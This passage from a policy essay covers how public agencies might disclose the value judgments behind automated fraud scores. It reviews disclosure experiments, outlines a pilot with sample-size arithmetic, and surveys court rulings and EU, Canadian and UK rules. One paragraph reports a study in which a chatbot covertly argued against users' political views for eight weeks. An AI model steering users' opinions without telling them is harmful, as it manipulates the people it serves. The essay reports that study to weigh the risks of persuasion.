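This favours specific notices over vague ones, but it also shows a drawback. The chatbot was defending the expert consensus, so the warnings made people less likely to accept sound advice. Without a notice, 34.4 per cent of people abandoned the misconception completely, compared with 22.1 per cent after the strongest warning. That warning also made people more argumentative. The partisan warnings were more hostile than the vague one as well as more detailed, since they linked the chatbot to political opponents. A value flag that names a minister could have a similar effect on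 an official who dislikes the minister's party. Giving the office and the date of the decision is probably safer than giving the politician's name.

Laboratory effects may be much larger than those in everyday use. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (2026), a chatbot argued against its users' views on universal basic income whenever the conversation allowed. Over eight weeks, this moved their attitudes by only 0.034 of a standard deviation, compared with about 0.84 after a single conversation for the group in DiGiuseppe and Robison's study that saw no notice. This is somewhat reassuring for operators of public chatbots, which have few chances to persuade people who rarely bring up politics, but less so for a department whose staff read fraud scores all day, because the same value judgment affects every recommendation they see.

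### Human advisers who disclose a conflict of interest

Researchers have studied disclosure by human advisers for much longer. Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2005), in *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, showed that disclosing a conflict of interest can make advice worse. Cain's dissertation of the same title describes the experiment in detail. It involved 147 students. Some estimated the value of coins in a jar that they saw for about ten seconds from three feet away, and earned more for accuracy. Other students examined the jar closely and advised them. Some of these advisers also earned more when the estimate was accurate, while others had a conflict of interest because they earned more when it was too high. The advice sheet disclosed this conflict in half of those cases.

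| | No conflict | Hidden conflict | Disclosed conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average advice | $16.48 | $20.16 | $24.16 |
| Average estimate | $14.21 | $16.81 | $18.14 |
| Average size of error | $5.25 | $5.14 | $6.69 |

The jars were worth $18.16 on average. With disclosure, the average estimate was almost exactly right, but only because large errors in both directions cancelled out. Students who knew about the conflict discounted the advice more, but the extra discount was under $2.50, and the advisers had raised their figures by $4.

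Cain suggests that some advisers felt free to exaggerate because they had warned their audience, and that others exaggerated because they expected the audience to discount their advice. Later experiments sometimes found that disclosure improved advice. Cain and Banker (2020), in *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?*, object that those experiments made it unrealistically easy to tell when an adviser was lying, whereas most doctors with conflicts of interest believe their own advice.

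A scoring model doesn't earn commissions or feel guilt, so these motives can apply only to the people responsible for it. Officials who have put a warning on every score may feel freer to keep a harsh threshold or postpone a fairness test. Cain and Banker think the most consequential side effect of disclosure may be its use as a substitute for removing the conflict of interest.

Disclosure can also improve the discloser's behaviour. *Nothing to Declare* reports three experiments, with real money at stake, in which disclosure could do this when advisers were able to avoid the conflict of interest. A department can choose its threshold, so it might choose more carefully if it had to state who made the choice.

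A question about trust would miss some of the ways readers can react to a disclosure. *The Burden of Disclosure*, by Sah, Loewenstein and Cain, reports six experiments showing that disclosure could reduce people's trust in advice while increasing the pressure they felt to follow it, because they felt obliged to satisfy the adviser's interest. An official who learns that her own minister chose a weighting might likewise think the weighting too harsh and still follow it more closely.

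A smaller experiment in Cain's dissertation is more worrying for value flags, because a specific warning failed along with a vague one. In it, 112 students answered questions such as the population of the United States after being given a suggested answer that was 50 per cent too high or too low. Some read that the suggestion came from someone who wanted an artificially high or low answer, and others read only that the person may have wanted to influence them one way or another. The suggestions strongly affected the answers, and none of the warnings made a significant difference. However, the students had no way of knowing how far to adjust. A value flag gives the result under another weighting, so the reader doesn't have to guess the correction.

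### Scientists who state their values

A conflict of interest is a reason to suspect an adviser, but a weighting may be a legitimate policy, so experiments on scientists who state their values are a closer comparison for a value flag. In *Values in environmental research*, Elliott, McCright and colleagues (2017) showed Americans a slide from a talk by a fictional scientist about bisphenol A, a chemical used in plastics. The scientist prioritized economic growth on some slides, public health on others, and neither on the rest. In the first experiment, with 494 people, the scientist concluded either that the chemical caused harm or that it did not. In the second, with 482, the scientist recommended either more or less regulation.

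Stating a value never significantly increased trust, even among people who shared it. In the first experiment, trust on a seven-point scale was 0.89 points lower when the scientist favoured growth and 0.46 lower when the scientist favoured health. In the second, favouring growth lowered trust by 1.05 points, but favouring health made no significant difference. In the first experiment, people who shared the scientist's values still trusted the scientist less if the conclusion suited those values. This is a problem for a value flag, because the recommendation always suits the weighting that produced it.

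In *Values disclosures and trust in science*, Hicks and Lobato (2022) repeated the first experiment with 988 people and a different measure of trust. Stating a value lowered the score by only 0.12 points, which could be due to chance (95 per cent confidence interval −0.28 to 0.04). When they applied their statistical method to the original data, they still found a drop of 0.52, so the method doesn't explain the difference between the two results. They suggest that people may have become used to hearing scientists talk about protecting public health during the Covid-19 pandemic.

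The scientist's particular value and finding seem to have mattered more than whether the scientist disclosed a value. Hicks and Lobato's participants rated a scientist who disclosed favouring health about 0.65 points higher than one who disclosed favouring growth. They rated a scientist who found the chemical harmful one point higher than one who found it harmless. Liberals outnumbered conservatives by more than two to one in this sample, so other groups might react differently. Still, a department should expect reactions to a flag to depend on whether readers like the weighting and the result. In both studies, participants gave their opinions of a stranger and were not asked to act on the scientist's advice.

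### Three notices for one claim

Suppose a department's model gives a benefit claim a 30 per cent chance of containing an overpayment. The department counts a missed overpayment as four times as bad as a wrongful investigation, which gives a threshold of 20 per cent under Elkan's rule, so the system selects the claim. The official who opens it could see any of these notices:

| Notice | Wording |
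|---|---|
| General disclaimer | "AI scores can be inaccurate. Check the evidence before you decide." |
| Vague bias warning | "This system may reflect biases in its data or design. Please be alert to them." |
| Value flag | "This claim has a 30% chance of containing an overpayment. We select claims above 20% because we count a missed overpayment as four times as bad as a wrongful investigation. The benefits minister approved this weighting on 2 March 2026. If we counted the two errors equally, we would not select this claim." |

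The official can act on the general disclaimer only by reading the file, which she should do anyway. *The Transparency Trap* (Todkar, 2026) found that the position of such disclaimers made no significant difference to how much people said they were influenced. It also found that some people took a disclaimer as a sign of honesty and trusted the system more. The study had only 52 respondents, so this is weak evidence. A reminder about accuracy is still reasonable when someone first uses a system, as in GOV.UK Chat, but it doesn't disclose a value judgment.

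The vague bias warning is worse, because it raises a suspicion the official can't check. She doesn't know whom the system might disadvantage or by how much, so she has to guess. One official may assume the model is unfair to migrants and clear their claims, while another assumes its designers were too lenient towards them, and both could believe they were following the instruction.

The value flag shows the official that about seven in ten claims with this score contain no overpayment, so she can treat the claimant accordingly. She can also explain why the department chose the claim. If she thinks the weighting is too harsh, she knows whose decision to challenge and doesn't have to work around it one file at a time. But the flag doesn't show whether the 30 per cent is correct, so the department still has to check the model's accuracy.

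The flag is also much longer than the other two notices, so someone with forty files to read may skip it. The department could show the probability and threshold on the screen and put the rest behind a link, but fewer people would then read about the weighting.

The flag's last sentence is the riskiest because it could encourage selective adherence. For officials who must apply the 20 per cent threshold, the department could replace that sentence with "You may clear this claim if the file explains the risk," or test both versions.

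### Designing the pilot

None of the studies cited here tested a value flag. Gaudeul and colleagues gave a similar warning about a discriminatory model, but it didn't show what a different weighting would recommend. The other experiments mostly involved students or members of the public, not officials deciding benefit claims. We therefore don't know whether a flag would improve officials' decisions or lead them to treat some groups more leniently, or whether they would still read it after several months.

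A department could find out by randomly assigning officials to four groups, one for each notice and one with no notice. All the officials should work on the same closed or invented files, so the test doesn't delay a real payment. Each should see only one kind of notice, because someone who has read the flag on one file will remember the weighting when she opens the next.

The pilot should measure decisions as well as stated trust. *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024), a survey of earlier research, describes a study in which people rated an adviser as less competent after learning that it was an AI, but were just as willing to use its advice. People also struggle to report what influenced them. Todkar's respondents rated the influence of disclaimers at 3.25 out of 5 overall, and at 3.12 even when there was no disclaimer. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*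 (2026) recorded both what people said about their reliance on AI and what they did. A department that did the same could see where the two differ.

#### Good advice and bad advice

*Show me the evidence* (2026) defines overreliance as accepting an AI system's output when it is wrong, or leaving a decision to the system when that is inappropriate. To measure the first kind, the pilot needs files in which the advice is wrong and the official could discover the error. For example, the model may have counted a bank transfer as undeclared income when a letter shows that it was compensation the rules exclude, so the official should override the recommendation and clear the claim. A claim isn't suitable merely because it turned out to contain no overpayment, since most claims given a 30 per cent chance of overpayment contain none.

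The pilot also needs files in which nothing explains the risk and department policy therefore requires an investigation. Without these files, a notice that made officials distrust every recommendation would look like a success.

The figures in this example are invented. Suppose the system selects 1,000 claims. In 100 of them, the file shows that the model was wrong and there is no overpayment. Each of the other 900 has a 30 per cent chance of containing an overpayment.

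| | No notice | Notice A | Notice B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong recommendations overridden | 30 of 100 | 40 of 100 | 40 of 100 |
| Sound recommendations overridden | 90 of 900 | 180 of 900 | 90 of 900 |

Both notices lead officials to catch ten more of the model's mistakes, but notice A also leads them to clear another 90 claims that they should have investigated. About 27 of those contain an overpayment and 63 don't, so notice A spares 73 people a needless investigation but causes officials to miss 27 overpayments. If each missed overpayment counts as four needless investigations, the harm is 108 against a benefit of 73, and the department should reject the notice. If the errors count equally, it does more good than harm. The department therefore has to judge the pilot by its declared weighting, and should publish the raw counts so that critics can apply their own.

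#### How many people to test

Suppose officials without a notice correctly override 30 per cent of wrong recommendations, and the department wants to detect a rise to 40 per cent. With the usual 5 per cent significance level and an 80 per cent chance of detecting a real rise of that size, the number of people needed in each group is

n = [1.96 × √(2 × 0.35 × 0.65) + 0.84 × √(0.3 × 0.7 + 0.4 × 0.6)]² / (0.4 − 0.3)² ≈ 356

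The 0.35 is the average of the two rates. Four groups would need 1,424 people. If the department compares the flag with each of the other three groups, it should use a stricter significance level to avoid a chance finding, which raises the number to about 475 per group. Detecting a smaller rise, from 30 to 35 per cent, takes about 1,377 people per group, even for a single comparison.

These figures assume that each person makes one decision on a wrong recommendation. Few departments can spare that many staff, but fewer are needed if each official decides several files. The saving is limited because an official who is cautious on one file tends to be cautious on the others. If each official decides ten files with wrong recommendations, and the correlation between one official's decisions is 0.2, the 356 decisions must be multiplied by 1 + (10 − 1) × 0.2, or 2.8. Each group then needs about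 1,000 decisions, or 100 officials.

Sound recommendations need a separate sample-size calculation. To rule out a rise of more than five percentage points in mistaken overrides, from a starting rate of 10 per cent, the department would need about 446 independent decisions per group at a one-sided 5 per cent level. A non-significant result in a smaller sample wouldn't show that the notice was harmless.

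#### Whether people read and remember it

Gallegos and colleagues checked whether participants believed the label they had seen. A department could check officials' understanding by asking who set the threshold and what would happen to the claim if the errors counted equally. It should still include everyone in the main comparison, whatever their answers. Officials who read notices carefully may also decide more carefully, so leaving out the rest would make the flag look more effective than it is.

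A one-day test will also miss habituation. The department could repeat the questions and the planted files after two or three months, when officials will have seen the flag hundreds of times. It should compare overrides between groups of claimants each time, using files that differ only in details such as the claimant's name.

The department should write down in advance which results would lead it to drop the notice. A rise in mistaken overrides would be a good reason. Finding no change in decisions would not necessarily be one, because the notice is also meant to tell officials whose choice they are applying. If they can say whose choice it is after three months, and their decisions are no worse, the notice has partly worked.

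## Explanation duties and court challenges

A department that has tested its notices may still have to defend its system in court. Challengers have asked courts for warnings, the means to check a score, an explanation of how a system works, its source code, and proof that someone tested it for bias. No court in the cases below ordered an agency to disclose a value judgment as such, but the rulings affect how safely an agency can claim to be neutral.

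### Warnings for judges

Eric Loomis pleaded guilty in Wisconsin to fleeing a traffic officer and driving a car without its owner's consent. Prosecutors also believed he had driven the car in a drive-by shooting, which he denied. His pre-sentence report included high scores on all three scales of COMPAS, the commercial tool that predicts reoffending. The trial judge cited the scores when he ruled out probation, and he sentenced Loomis to six years in prison and five under supervision. Loomis appealed, arguing that he couldn't check the scores because the company kept its method secret, that they described groups and not him, and that they took his sex into account.

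In the Wisconsin Supreme Court's *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016), the justices rejected all three arguments. They reasoned that Loomis had seen the same report as the judge and could have corrected the 21 answers about his record. But they limited what judges may do with a score. It may not determine whether someone goes to prison or how severe the sentence is, and it may not be the deciding factor in whether an offender can live safely under supervision. The judge must give independent reasons for the sentence. Every report that includes COMPAS scores must also warn the judge that:

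- the company has relied on trade secrecy to withhold how it weighs factors and calculates scores
- the scores identify groups of high-risk offenders, not a particular high-risk person
- some studies have raised questions about whether the tool disproportionately rates minority offenders as high risk
- the tool compares defendants with a national sample, nobody had yet validated it for Wisconsin, and such tools need constant monitoring
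- the tool's purpose was to help the corrections department with treatment, supervision and parole, not to help judges with sentencing

Most of these warnings are about accuracy. The justices came closer to a value judgment elsewhere in the opinion, noting that sentences also serve retribution and deterrence, which a risk score doesn't address. A judge who read that beside the score would know what the score leaves out, but the compulsory warning says only that the tool was not developed for sentencing.

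*State v. Loomis* (2017), a comment in the *Harvard Law Review*, predicted that the warnings would change little. They don't indicate how serious the criticisms are, so a judge can't tell how far to discount a score. Most judges also lack the information and expertise to work it out, and one justice admitted that her court had struggled to understand COMPAS. Judges also face official encouragement to use such tools, and people tend to anchor on a number they have seen. The comment favored stricter measures, such as excluding tools with secret methods.

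The first of these criticisms is the most convincing, and it fits Cain's experiment, in which students who knew that a suggested answer was skewed still failed to correct for it. The comment's claim that people rarely defy an algorithm is less persuasive, since judges in Wisconsin, Utah and Kentucky have often done so. In Loomis's own case, the trial judge had not seen the new warnings, but the justices upheld the sentence because he said he would have imposed the same one without the scores. Requiring a warning also does little for a defendant if a judge can make up for its absence by giving that assurance.

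### The means to check a score

From 2011, Houston's school district rated teachers partly by how much their pupils' test results improved compared with the state average. A software company, SAS, calculated the scores with a secret method. The district aimed to keep no more than 15 per cent of the teachers it rated ineffective, and made low scores a ground for not renewing a contract. Nine teachers and their union sued, arguing that the district was threatening their jobs without due process.

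In the US District Court for the Southern District of Texas' *Amended Summary Judgment Opinion* (2017), Judge Stephen Smith allowed one of the teachers' claims to go to trial. The teachers had no meaningful way to verify their scores. The district didn't verify them either, and the teachers' expert could not reproduce them even with far more access to the code than a teacher would get. When the district found a mistake, it would not promptly correct it, because a new analysis would cost money and could change every other teacher's score. Smith wrote that if a secret algorithm is incompatible with due process, the remedy is to overturn the policy of using it for such decisions. He did not suggest that SAS had to reveal its secrets.

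Loomis had lost even though the method behind his scores was as secret as the one used in Houston. But he could check most of the information used to calculate his scores, and the justices accepted that the scores had not affected his sentence. The Houston teachers could check very little, and the district had based its dismissal policy on their scores. An agency can therefore defend a secret method more easily when the output has little influence on the decision, but the method is also least useful in those cases.

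The teachers' other claims failed. They argued that the scores had no rational connection with good teaching because the scores were volatile and biased against teachers of certain classes. Smith replied that the Constitution allows governments to use "blunt tools" that may produce only marginal results. He had separated the question of whether SAS had calculated a score correctly, which led to the surviving claim, from the question of whether the score measured effectiveness. On the latter, the district needed only a debatable reason for using the scores.

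Most of the value judgments fall under the second question. They include the decision to judge teachers by growth in test results and the decision to set the boundary of the lowest rating at −2, which gave teachers with scores of −1.99 and −2.01 different ratings although the expert saw no meaningful difference between them. The ruling left both choices in place. The case then settled, and the American Federation of Teachers said the settlement ended dismissals based on these scores in Houston, because the district had no contractor able or willing to meet the court's standard.

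### An explanation of the method

European claimants have got further by relying on rights to privacy and data protection. The Dutch government used a system called SyRI to combine personal data from many public bodies and identify people who might be committing benefit or tax fraud. Civil society groups and two individuals challenged the law behind it. The Hague District Court (2020) accepted that fighting fraud was a pressing social need but held that the law violated the right to private life under the European Convention on Human Rights.

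The government told the court that SyRI gave a person points for each risk indicator, with more points for unlikely ones, and flagged nobody below a cut-off. It did not publish the indicators or explain publicly how the model worked, and it gave the court no way to check that inspectors had validated them. Nor did it tell the people affected that a risk report existed. The government had used SyRI only in districts it considered problem areas, and the judges could not assess whether the risk of bias against poorer people or immigrants was under control. A human check for false positives did not satisfy them, because the final selection was secret too.

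A government that tells a European court its system is objective may therefore have to prove it. The judges said, however, that other legal safeguards might compensate for the secrecy. They also asked which objective facts justified treating somebody as a higher risk, but not why the cut-off was where it was.

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts decisions based "solely" on automated processing and gives people a right to information about the logic involved. After a lender refused a German woman a loan, the credit agency SCHUFA disclosed her score but withheld the factors behind it and their weighting as trade secrets. It also argued that lenders, not SCHUFA, made the decisions. The CJEU (2023), the EU's highest court, held that producing a score is an automated decision if the lender draws strongly on it. According to the German court hearing her case, banks refused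 a consumer loan in almost every case where the applicant had a low score.

A public agency in the EU probably can't avoid these rules by having an official sign each letter if officials nearly always follow the score. If they often depart from it, as judges do with risk scores, the agency has a better argument that people are making the decisions. Claimants would then have a weaker right to an explanation of the score, even though it influenced the result.

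In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the CJEU explained what the right includes. A mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract worth €10 a month after an automated credit check, although the information Dun & Bradstreet gave her suggested that her credit was good. The court held that she could demand a clear explanation of the "procedure and principles actually applied" to her data. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed account of every step would be enough. If a company claims trade secrecy, it must show the disputed material to a court or regulator, which then weighs the company's interests against the customer's. Austrian law could not deny access as a general rule whenever it would reveal a trade secret.

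The judges added that it might be enough to tell the customer how different data would have changed the result. Loi and colleagues criticised this kind of explanation, and it would not tell a benefits claimant how the department had weighed delay against fraud. But "principles" could reasonably include a threshold. Dun & Bradstreet said it had reached the favourable result by weighting the customer's data equally, and the judges also required it to explain why the real result differed. A claimant could use this passage to ask how an agency weighted her data, though the judges didn't say that she may ask why it chose those weights.

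### The source code

In Spain, a program called BOSCO decides who qualifies as a vulnerable consumer for a discount on electricity bills. Civio (2025), a foundation that campaigns for open government, says it first asked for the source code in 2018 and lost repeatedly in the lower courts. Spain's Supreme Court granted access in *Sentencia núm. 1119/2025* (Tribunal Supremo, 2025). By Civio's account, the judges treated access to public information as a constitutional right that neither national security nor intellectual property can limit absolutely. Tahirí Moreno (2025), in *La transparencia algorítmica en la Administración Pública*, regards the case as a guiding precedent for algorithmic transparency, but argues that the court misjudged a basic fact about access to the code.

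Disclosing source code is a good remedy for a program like BOSCO, which applies fixed eligibility rules, because a programmer can compare the code with the regulation and find where they differ. Disclosure is less useful for a fraud model. The code might show a threshold of 0.2, but not whether a minister considered a missed overpayment four times as bad as a wrongful investigation or nobody had considered the matter.

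Murray-Rust and colleagues distinguish nominal transparency, where an organisation releases information, from effective transparency, where people can understand and use it. For most applicants, code is only nominally transparent, although a group like Civio can use it on their behalf. A 2026 paper by Quintana, apparently the judge who drafted the BOSCO ruling, treats giving reasons as a substantial requirement for automated decisions and discusses it separately from access to code.

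### Evidence that somebody tested for bias

Agencies have also lost cases without proof that their systems were biased. Jeffrey Ewert, a Métis man serving life sentences in Canada, objected to five psychological and actuarial tools that the prison service used to assess his risk. The tools' developers had tested them mainly on non-Indigenous people. In *Ewert v. Canada* (2018), the Supreme Court of Canada held that the service had breached its statutory duty to take all reasonable steps to ensure that its information about prisoners was accurate. The service had known of the concerns since 2000 and kept using the tools without checking whether they were valid for Indigenous prisoners. Ewert lost his constitutional claims, partly because he had not shown that the tools were inaccurate for this group.

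The Court of Appeal of England and Wales reached a similar result in *Bridges* (2020). South Wales Police had used facial recognition software to compare faces in crowds with watchlists, and Ed Bridges, a civil liberties campaigner, was nearby on two occasions. The judges found no clear evidence that the software was biased, but the police had never tried to establish whether it made more mistakes with women or ethnic minorities. The manufacturer would not release its training data, for commercial reasons. The judges thought this understandable, but held that it did not relieve the police of their duty to promote equality. An officer checked each match before anyone approached a member of the public, but the judges held that this did not satisfy the duty either.

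After these rulings, having no evidence of bias is a poor defence for an agency that hasn't looked for it. But neither court told the agency which measure of fairness to use. These measures can conflict, so an agency that reports passing a fairness test should say which measure it used.

Bridges won on another ground that bears more directly on value judgments. Police policies left individual officers too much discretion over whom to put on a watchlist and where to use the cameras. The judges thus expected the police to make those choices in a published policy, though not to justify them as the best ones.

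### Robodebt

Australia's Robodebt scheme shows how a disputed legal assumption can look like simple arithmetic. Between 2015 and 2019 the government compared welfare payments with the tax office's records of annual income. Welfare law based each payment on the person's earnings that fortnight. The tax records often didn't show this, so the system divided the annual figure by 26 and assumed the person had earned the same amount every fortnight.

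Suppose a woman earns nothing for the first 13 fortnights of the year and claims benefits. She then finds a job and earns A$2,000 a fortnight for the other 13, or A$26,000 in all. Averaging spreads this income over the whole year, at A$1,000 a fortnight. Under a simplified rule that cuts the benefit by 50 cents for each dollar earned above A$100 a fortnight, the system calculates that she was overpaid A$450 in each of the first 13 fortnights and bills her A$5,850. She owes nothing, because she had no earnings in those fortnights, even though each step of the calculation is correct.

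Australia's Robodebt scheme wrongly claimed about A$1.76 billion from some 433,000 people. They were left to disprove the debts, sometimes with payslips several years old. In November 2019, in a case brought by Deanna Amato, the government conceded that averaged income alone could not support her debt. In 2023, a royal commission called the scheme "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal" and reported that department lawyers had warned about the method as early as 2014.

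If the letters had stated the assumption ("We have assumed that you earned the same amount every fortnight"), many people would have seen at once why the figure was wrong. A value flag would have been the wrong remedy, because the government had no right to choose how much averaging to tolerate. A reviewer who looks for value judgments should therefore also list the legal assumptions and ask a lawyer to approve each one. American agencies have another reason to do this. As Caputo notes, the Supreme Court's *Loper Bright* decision of 2024 ended judges' deference to agencies' interpretations of law, so an interpretation hidden in software gets no special protection.

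### When people can rely on wrong advice

In the United States, people who act on a government chatbot's mistake usually can't hold the government to its answer. In *Federal Crop Insurance Corporation v. Merrill* (1947), Idaho farmers insured their wheat after a local agent of a federal insurer said that it qualified, but a published regulation excluded most of the crop. After drought destroyed the crop, the Supreme Court held that the regulation applied whether or not the farmers had known about it.

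*Office of Personnel Management v. Richmond* (1990) involved a retired navy welder who asked how much he could earn without losing his disability pension. A navy employee gave him an outdated rule, and he lost about six months of payments by following it. The Supreme Court ruled against him because the Constitution allows the Treasury to pay out only what Congress has authorised. If a clerk's mistake could create a right to payment, clerks could in effect change the law. The majority also worried that agencies afraid of being sued would give less advice. That concern is real, but the rule makes the person who asked bear the whole loss from the agency's error.

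There are exceptions for punishment. The Internal Revenue Service must cancel a tax penalty that resulted from its wrong written advice if the taxpayer asked in writing and gave accurate information, though she still owes the tax. The government also generally can't convict someone for conduct that a responsible official told her was legal. Neither exception clearly covers a chatbot, because a court could doubt that its reply, though written, is an official's considered advice.

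British courts are somewhat more generous. A public body may have to keep a promise if it was clear, unambiguous and without relevant qualification, and if the person had disclosed all the relevant facts. But a promise can't normally entitle someone to a payment that legislation forbids. If GOV.UK Chat wrongly told a pensioner to keep her winter fuel payment, she would have a weak case. The reminder to double-check answers would weaken her case further, because the department could call that reminder a qualification.

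In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a Canadian tribunal ordered the airline to pay C$650.88 in damages after its chatbot misinformed a passenger about bereavement fares. The airline argued that the correct rule was elsewhere on its website, but the tribunal saw no reason why a customer should have to check one part of the site against another. That reasoning would also apply to a citizen using a government website, though a government can invoke defences that an airline can't.

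A general disclaimer on a public chatbot does little for an American agency, because the law already protects it. It may help a British agency but hurt the user. The disclaimer does not compensate users in either country who followed a wrong answer.

### The duties in force

Legislators and governments have also imposed duties that apply before anyone sues. The table gives the position in December 2026.

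| Rule | Who gets the information | What they get | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Articles 13–15 and 22 | People subject to solely automated decisions | Meaningful information about the logic and consequences | In force since 2018 |
| EU AI Act, Article 13 | Agencies that use high-risk systems | Purpose, accuracy, known risks and how to interpret the output | From 2 December 2027 |
| EU AI Act, Article 14 | Officials who oversee high-risk systems | The means to understand, disregard or stop the system | From 2 December 2027 |
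| EU AI Act, Article 50 | Users of chatbots | Notice that they are dealing with AI, unless it is obvious | Since 2 August 2026 |
| EU AI Act, Article 86 | People whom a decision significantly affects | The system's role and the main elements of the decision | Since 2 August 2026, but see below |
| Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making | Clients of federal departments, and the public | Notice, an explanation and a published impact assessment | In force; latest revision June 2025 |
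| UK Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard | The public | A record of how a tool works and how staff use it | Compulsory for central departments as policy, not by statute |

The EU postponed most of its rules for high-risk AI systems by 16 months, from August 2026 to December 2027. High-risk systems include those that public authorities use to assess whether people are eligible for essential benefits. Authorities already using such a system before the rules start to apply have until August 2030 to comply. Article 86, which gives people a right to an explanation, is in a different chapter from the postponed rules, so it seems to have taken effect in August 2026 as planned. But it covers only high-risk systems, and the rules that classify them were among those postponed, so an agency could argue that nobody can use the right before December 2027.

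Canada's directive is more detailed about explanations. When a department uses a system to help it deny a benefit, it must explain the system's role, the data, the criteria used to evaluate the data, the output and the main factors behind the decision, unless the system is in the lowest of four impact levels. Those criteria could include a threshold. The British standard asks departments to describe a tool's purpose, data, risks and human oversight, but they can leave out information that is exempt under freedom of information law. DWP did this with most details of its model for Universal Credit advances.

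### Whether any rule requires disclosure of value judgments

Most of these duties concern data, logic, accuracy or the system's role. A department could meet them by explaining that a claim scored 30 per cent against a threshold of 20, without saying how it weighed the two kinds of error, although a few rules require more.

The EU AI Act will require the developer of a high-risk system to keep a technical file that records what the system is designed to optimise for, the main design choices and the assumptions behind them. The file must also describe any trade-offs the developer made in meeting the Act's requirements. These records could reveal a good deal about value judgments, but they are for regulators, not for officials or claimants.

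Canada's impact assessment comes closest to a public duty of disclosure. It includes a question about any trade-offs departments considered between clients' interests and the programme's objectives, and departments must publish the results. A department could use its answer to disclose how it weighed fraud against delay. But the question covers the whole project, a department can answer it with a vague sentence, and a claimant would have to find the document herself.

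English judges have developed a more general principle that a department must publish enough of a policy for the people it affects to make informed representations. The UK Supreme Court set this out in *Lumba* (2011), where it held that the Home Office had acted unlawfully by publishing one policy on detaining foreign offenders while secretly applying a much harsher one. A fraud threshold arguably falls under this principle, since it determines whose payment the department delays. The department has a reason to withhold the exact score and the indicators, because publishing them could help fraudsters stay below the threshold. That reason does not extend to the fact that a minister chose to accept more delay for honest claimants.

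The American order on neutral AI permits some ideological judgments if the user can readily find out about them, but it doesn't require agencies to reveal the weightings they choose themselves. Caputo proposes a "Model and System Dossier" that would put a system's purpose, tests, monitoring and versions into the official record that judges review. An update that in effect changed a rule would require a new legal process, and judges would defer to agencies that had audited their systems properly. A benefits office, for example, could not quietly lower its threshold from 20 to 10 per cent as a software update. No American court has adopted these proposals.

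The largest recent change in American administrative law affects who is responsible for agency decisions, not what agencies must explain. In *Trump v. Slaughter*, decided on 29 June 2026, the Supreme Court ended Congress's power to protect the heads of expert agencies from being fired by the president. In Caputo's reading, the decision makes it easier for the public to know whom to hold responsible. Citizens may now find it easier to blame the president for a threshold, but the ruling doesn't help them find out that the threshold exists.

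### Whether disclosure helps the agency in court

The cases suggest that omitting a value flag is usually riskier for a department than including one, although its lawyers may advise that a flag gives opponents something to attack. The Dutch government lost over SyRI largely because it would not show how the system worked, and South Wales Police lost partly because they had no tests to show. In Houston, by contrast, the district's choice of what to measure survived severe criticism because judges give governments wide latitude on such choices. A properly authorised weighting is therefore one of the easier things to defend. American agencies also have to defend a decision with the reasons they gave at the time, so a record that explains the weighting is more useful than an explanation that lawyers write after the claim arrives.

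Disclosure does hurt an agency with a fault to hide, such as a threshold that nobody with the proper authority chose. In the United States, publishing a threshold that binds staff could also help challengers argue that the agency should have consulted the public before adopting it. In Britain, benefits officials who must apply a threshold without exceptions could face a further claim, because a body with discretion may not refuse to consider individual circumstances. But the flag would only reveal these faults. The agency can correct them before launch, and a determined opponent may uncover them anyway.

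Unlike a specific warning, a vague notice that a system "may reflect biases" can be used against an agency as evidence that it knew of a possible problem. In *Ewert*, the prison service's long knowledge of the concerns counted against it because it had not acted on them. An agency that publishes such a notice should be ready to show what tests it ran and what it did about the results.

An inaccurate flag may be worse than none. If a department lowers its threshold to 15 per cent without updating the 20 per cent figure in its notices, it will be applying one policy and publishing another, as the Home Office did in *Lumba*. The software should take the figure in the notice from the same setting that selects the claims, and the department should keep dated copies of the notice and the setting.
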